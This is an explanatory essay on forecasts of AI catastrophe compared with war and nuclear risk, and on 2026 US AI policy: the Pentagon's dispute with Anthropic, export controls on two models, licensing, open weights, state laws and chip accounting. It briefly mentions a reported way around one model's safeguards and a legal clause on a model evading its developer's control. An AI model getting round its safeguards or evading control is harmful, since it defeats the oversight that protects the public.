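The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. The AI experts thought AI was more likely to cause either outcome than the nuclear experts thought nuclear weapons were.

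The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it paid participants partly for predicting one another's answers. The best predictors gave lower estimates of the risk. The median chance of an AI catastrophe was 3 percent among the five best-scoring AI experts, compared with 12 percent among AI experts overall. This may mean that better forecasters worry less, though the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them already knew how their colleagues thought.

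*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI look for the source of their dispute. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the skeptical group gave 0.12 percent. Again, neither group changed its views much.

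These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's short-term predictions with what happened. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI on other tests, and the superforecasters did so by more.

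It is tempting to conclude that the experts were also right about catastrophe, but the institute found no relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. A person can foresee that AI will become good at mathematics and still misjudge whether it will kill anyone. The superforecasters' low estimates did depend partly on slow progress, however. When the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labor arrived by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. (The first number differs from the one in the table because fewer people answered this survey.)

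### Newer panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organizations. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again defined as the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios.

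| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the share attributed to AI was about 30 percent. Much of the disagreement about AI's danger therefore comes from different expectations of how fast it will progress. AI has produced original mathematical proofs this year, so the slow scenario already looks doubtful for mental work, but robots are still far from matching people at most physical tasks.

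The panel thinks at least one much smaller disaster is more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the general public 35 percent.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports numbers that sound far more alarming. The researchers questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The panel came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. It gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk it considered at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The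 highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. Even with practical safety measures, the panel put all 24 risks above 5 percent.

But a catastrophic outcome in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. AI could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the institute's panel expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. If the experts counted cumulative losses, ordinary fraud could therefore pass $100 billion within five years, though AI would be responsible for only part of it.

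The numbers also make little sense as separate predictions of mass death. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030, the chance of at least one happening would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 percent. The study is better evidence of which risks experts consider most serious than of how many people AI will kill.

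Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but give each of them less time to think. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Those asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median estimate of 5 percent. Others, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. A narrower cause cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, which suggests that many respondents were giving an impression of how serious the danger is rather than a calculated probability.

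Some of the highest estimates come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who had agreed with Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone, put the chance of this at more than 10 percent within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This is his personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Hubinger knows the technology unusually well, but no AI system has killed people on a large scale, so nobody can learn from working with AI how often that happens.

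### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The next table converts some of these estimates into an average yearly chance and adds two more. The science magazine Nautilus reports that Clauset estimated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, about 12 percent of the people now alive. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed nuclear experts, whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths, by 2045.

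| Event | Basis | Estimate | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with at least 16.6 million battle deaths | Wars since 1823 | 43% in a century | 0.56% |
| War with a billion battle deaths | Wars since 1823 | 50% in 1,339 years | 0.05% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, over 10 million deaths | Nuclear experts, 2024 | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
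| AI kills over 10% of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | AI experts, 2022 | 12% by 2100 | 0.16% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| AI kills everyone | Hubinger's personal estimate, 2026 | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% |

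The groups' estimates of the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity range from somewhat below the estimates for war to about three times as high. The comparison people make most often, between AI and a world war, has the least evidence behind it. The historical record implies a fairly high chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War, but none of these surveys included a question about how likely AI is to kill 60 or 80 million people. Their questions were about 50 deaths, a million deaths, or more than 800 million.

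A yearly average also suits war better than AI. Clauset's model assumes that the danger of war is the same every year, whereas most people who worry about AI expect its danger to grow as it becomes more capable. In 2022, the AI experts gave a 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 5 percent chance by 2050, so the yearly risk they implied was more than five times as high after 2030. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years in which AI may change very quickly, so extending it over a century would be a mistake.

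The estimates also depend on who is surveyed. About 42 percent of the experts in the 2022 tournament, and 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months debating existential catastrophe may find it more plausible than their colleagues do.

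According to the same discussion, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage. An institute employee thought the wording would affect specialists less, which is plausible, since many had thought about the subject before. But even an effect a hundredth as large, a factor of 10,000, would exceed most of the disagreements in the table.

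Some disasters fit more than one category. If AI misleads officials during a crisis and they start a nuclear war, one forecaster might blame AI and another nuclear weapons. Adding the chance of an AI catastrophe to the chance of a nuclear one would count such a war twice. The 2026 panel tried to avoid this ambiguity by asking about catastrophes that AI caused directly, but some experts replied that AI was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Clauset's figures leave AI out because his data end in 2003.

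### When a small chance of a larger disaster matters more

A less likely disaster can have the higher expected harm if it is large enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this century there is a 10 percent chance of a war that kills 70 million people and a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 820 million, or a tenth of humanity. The expected harm is then 7 million deaths from the war (0.1 × 70 million) and 8.2 million from AI (0.01 × 820 million), even though the war is ten times as likely.

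This reasoning is sound if both probabilities are about right, but the smaller one is usually less certain. If the chance of the AI catastrophe were 0.1 percent, close to the skeptics' estimate for a somewhat different outcome in the adversarial collaboration, the expected harm would fall to 820,000 deaths. At 20 percent, the worried group's figure, it would be 164 million, and calculating the expected harm doesn't help determine which group is right.

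The example also understates the expected harm from war, because it compares one of the worst things AI might do with a war of a size that has already happened, and larger wars are possible. In Clauset's fit, a war ten times as deadly is only about 70 percent less likely, so each tenfold range of war sizes adds about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. Adding a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 820 million people would raise the expected harm from war to 15.2 million deaths, nearly twice the figure for AI.

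Expected harm is least useful when an imagined disaster is so large that almost any probability makes it the most important problem. A one in 1,000 chance of human extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, while a one in a million chance means 8,200. The experiment with odds and percentages showed that few people can tell such small probabilities apart. A tiny probability should count when there is evidence for it, such as a record of near misses or a tested explanation of how the disaster would happen, but not just because nobody can prove it is zero.

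The risk with the largest expected harm does not always deserve the most money. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave the largest share to AI. After the tournament, it asked them how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and they gave the most to reducing nuclear risk. They presumably favored AI for the extra $10,000 because they thought existing efforts neglected it, so a little more money would achieve more there.

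## How governments have treated AI, as a weapon and as a commercial product

Officials have to decide how to treat AI before anyone can reliably estimate the odds of a catastrophe. Calling it a weapon leads to different rules about who may own, sell and use it than calling it a tool. No private American may own a nuclear warhead, and the contractors who help build warheads have no say in where the military aims them. A truck manufacturer can sell to almost anyone and can turn a customer away. In 2026 American officials often talked about advanced AI as though it were a weapon, but mostly relied on purchasing and trade laws.

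### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explained on the podcast EconTalk (2026) how the dispute began. In the summer of 2024 the Pentagon agreed to use Claude for classified work such as analyzing intelligence. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find, track and kill a target without human oversight. A year later the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept both restrictions. Claude was then the only large language model available on classified systems.

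In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

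According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had refused: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Ball thinks the law forbids much less surveillance than this suggests. Agencies can buy the location data that phone apps collect, and in many cases the law does not count this as surveillance. Until recently, they had too few analysts to study more than a small number of people this way. AI could do the work of millions of analysts, so a government might watch most of the population without breaking the law.

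The government normally applies the supply-chain label to companies from hostile countries, whose products an enemy might tamper with. Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which have so far disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again on August 27. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found the company's designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". As Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the ruling means the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude but may not punish the company for refusing its terms.

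The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April its judges declined to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

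On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

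Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it was about to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Ball says the agreement with OpenAI, one of the new suppliers, lacks Anthropic's contractual restrictions and relies on technical safeguards, such as a model that could recognize and refuse requests for domestic mass surveillance. If those safeguards work, the Pentagon has accepted limits in OpenAI's software similar to those it rejected in Anthropic's contract.

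The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" fits the tool view, because it leaves decisions about a product to the user. In its designation, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as an unreliable supplier, and the public could still buy Claude. Both facts support Wiblin's doubt that officials really saw Claude as a private nuclear weapon.

### Private property and control of the military

Ball grants, for the sake of argument, that the military can reasonably ask Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its AI, but he objects to how the government responded when the company refused. In his view, the government told Anthropic to accept its terms or be destroyed, which amounts to taking private property. Hegseth initially threatened to forbid defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which Ball compares to sanctions against a foreign enemy.

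The formal designation was narrower, since contractors could still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Ball thinks even this could cripple a young company. He asks whether Microsoft would have become so large if the Pentagon had banned Windows from its contractors' military work in the early 1990s. He also thinks foreign customers trust American technology companies partly because the companies are independent of the state, and that this trust will fade if the government can ruin a company that disagrees with it.

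Others reply that elected leaders should control the military. The podcast's host, Russ Roberts, put to Ball the argument that the government is responsible for keeping Americans safe, so a private company should not decide what the military may do. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Ben Thompson and Noah Smith made related arguments about private power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also argues that commanders cannot plan around a system if its vendor reserves control over lawful uses of it.

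This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which Ball and Judge Lin both accept. It is a much weaker one for stopping other agencies from using Claude or threatening the company's unrelated business. Democratic control also involves Congress and the courts. Ball points out that under an "any lawful use" clause, the administration decides what is lawful until a court stops it.

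The government's strongest argument, which Patel also accepts, is that an army should not depend on a supplier who can cut it off. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude on its classified systems, but the argument has weakened as the Pentagon has found other suppliers.

### Export controls on two models

In June the government went beyond its own purchases and restricted what Anthropic could sell to others. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

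Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that if the government recalled every model on such grounds, nearly all new releases would stop. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a clear legal process.

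The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The Commerce Department mainly controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department controls arms exports. So even in its most severe action against an AI model, the government used the system for potentially dangerous commercial goods rather than the one for arms. It had been stricter with encryption software, which it once treated as a munition.

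The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable went back on sale worldwide on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious use, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the arrangement a "fragile truce".

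On the day the department lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would not be wrong to call the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach*. The department allowed public sale to resume after less than three weeks in exchange for a promise to report misuse, which no government would do with an actual nuclear weapon.

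### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the June 12 order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The executive order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

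*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, supports its claim with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. The administration completed its framework in early August and has kept it secret.

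Conner accepts that the controls on Anthropic's models may have been justified, but he worries that a president could use the same power for other purposes. An administration could call its own party a trusted partner and give it a new model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. Outsiders might not find out. Conner works for a liberal think tank, but the criticism is not only liberal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that the voluntary program was really involuntary licensing.

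Conner's description seems accurate for the leading American companies, though the system lacks much of what normally comes with licensing. A company that wants to operate a nuclear power station can read the regulator's published rules and go to court if the regulator turns it down, while an AI developer has to guess what officials will object to. This lets officials play favorites. The system is also fragile, because it depends on developers being afraid to ignore a request.

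### Models that anyone can download

The June order worked because Fable and Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, it can no longer switch off the copies other people have downloaded. A 600-gigabyte file, a plausible size for a large model, takes about 80 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, people in dozens of countries could have had copies before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

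American export rules have generally not restricted AI models whose weights are public. The rules exempt most published software. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable models, but it exempted weights that were already public. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later.

New restrictions would also face constitutional challenges. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government little room to regulate downloadable models. Judges may have to decide whether publishing a model's weights is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case publishing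 weights qualifies.

As a result, the government can make a cooperative company withdraw a model within hours but can do little about a similar model that anyone can download. Raschka calculates that such a model may be only about three months away. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the danger if governments apply them at the right points. Controlling the weights themselves is useful only until their developer publishes them.

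### How much harm the law counts as catastrophic

Some American states have written definitions of catastrophic AI harm into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

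- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law therefore covers people misusing AI as well as AI acting by itself, without requiring anyone to decide whether AI is a weapon.

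The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set a higher threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's figure of more than 50 people and drops the ban on release.

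Even the low estimate for the Second World War, 60 million deaths, is 1.2 million times California's threshold of 50 people. An incident can also be catastrophic under these laws without hurting anyone. If an AI model carried out a cyberattack as costly as NotPetya without human oversight, the damage could exceed the financial threshold several times over. A politician who says that the law already recognizes AI's "catastrophic" risks may therefore be right, but the legal term includes events far smaller than a war.

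The low thresholds make sense given what the laws require. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Neither state can use its law to block a model's release. Requiring a safety plan for a risk to 50 people is reasonable, just as aviation regulators investigate crashes that kill far fewer. But the laws put everything above the threshold in the same category, so they add no requirements for a risk to millions.

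In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls these transparency laws and thinks they are no longer enough. He is known for comparing chip sales with arming North Korea, but for now he wants governments to regulate AI models much as they regulate aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei thinks stricter rules may be necessary later, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". He does not say what evidence would show that it had.

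Congress has not passed a law of this kind. As of December 4, 2026, its members had made three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill comes closest to licensing because it would require approval before every release of an advanced model. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Other bills are more limited. The AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, would require the department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

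### Counting chips and copying software

Nuclear safeguards depend on careful bookkeeping. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a plant's records with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If more plutonium or enriched uranium is missing than measurement errors can explain, somebody may have taken it. This method works because both materials are scarce and very hard to make. When South Africa gave up its six nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare the uranium it still held with its production records.

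Governments could keep similar accounts of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and a datacenter with 100,000 of them is difficult to hide because it uses more than 100 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors would also need to know much less about a company's secrets to count its chips than to inspect its software.

The accounts of AI chips would have to be very accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that manufacturers sell 5 million advanced chips in a year and that 50,000 are enough to train a dangerous model. If 1 percent of the chips went missing, that would be enough to train one such model. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants, where a 1 percent error on 8 metric tons of plutonium is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. Chip accounting starts from a much worse position. The Center for a New American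 Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before.

The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If better algorithms let the same chips do 2.5 times as much work each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 3,200 in three years. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, including many that companies had bought for ordinary business.

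Nuclear-style control is least useful after someone has copied a trained model. Police who recover stolen uranium know that the thief no longer has it, but if they recover a stolen model, the thief may still have other copies, and no inspector could prove that all of them were gone. Anthropic has called for a form of AI arms control. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks this may be imperative but will be hard to achieve. An agreement to limit computing power would be easier to check than one to limit copies.

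Chip controls would still matter after a model leaked, because a model needs chips to run. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few chips, but running a million copies at once would take an enormous number. Controls could limit a state that wanted a vast workforce of AI hackers or weapons researchers, or an AI system trying to spread across the world's computers. They would do little to stop a small group that needed one copy to help plan an attack.

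American policy in 2026 did not follow this logic. Letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China would give up some control over chips, the easiest part of AI to count. In June the administration instead restricted foreigners' access to two models that ran entirely on computers Anthropic controlled.
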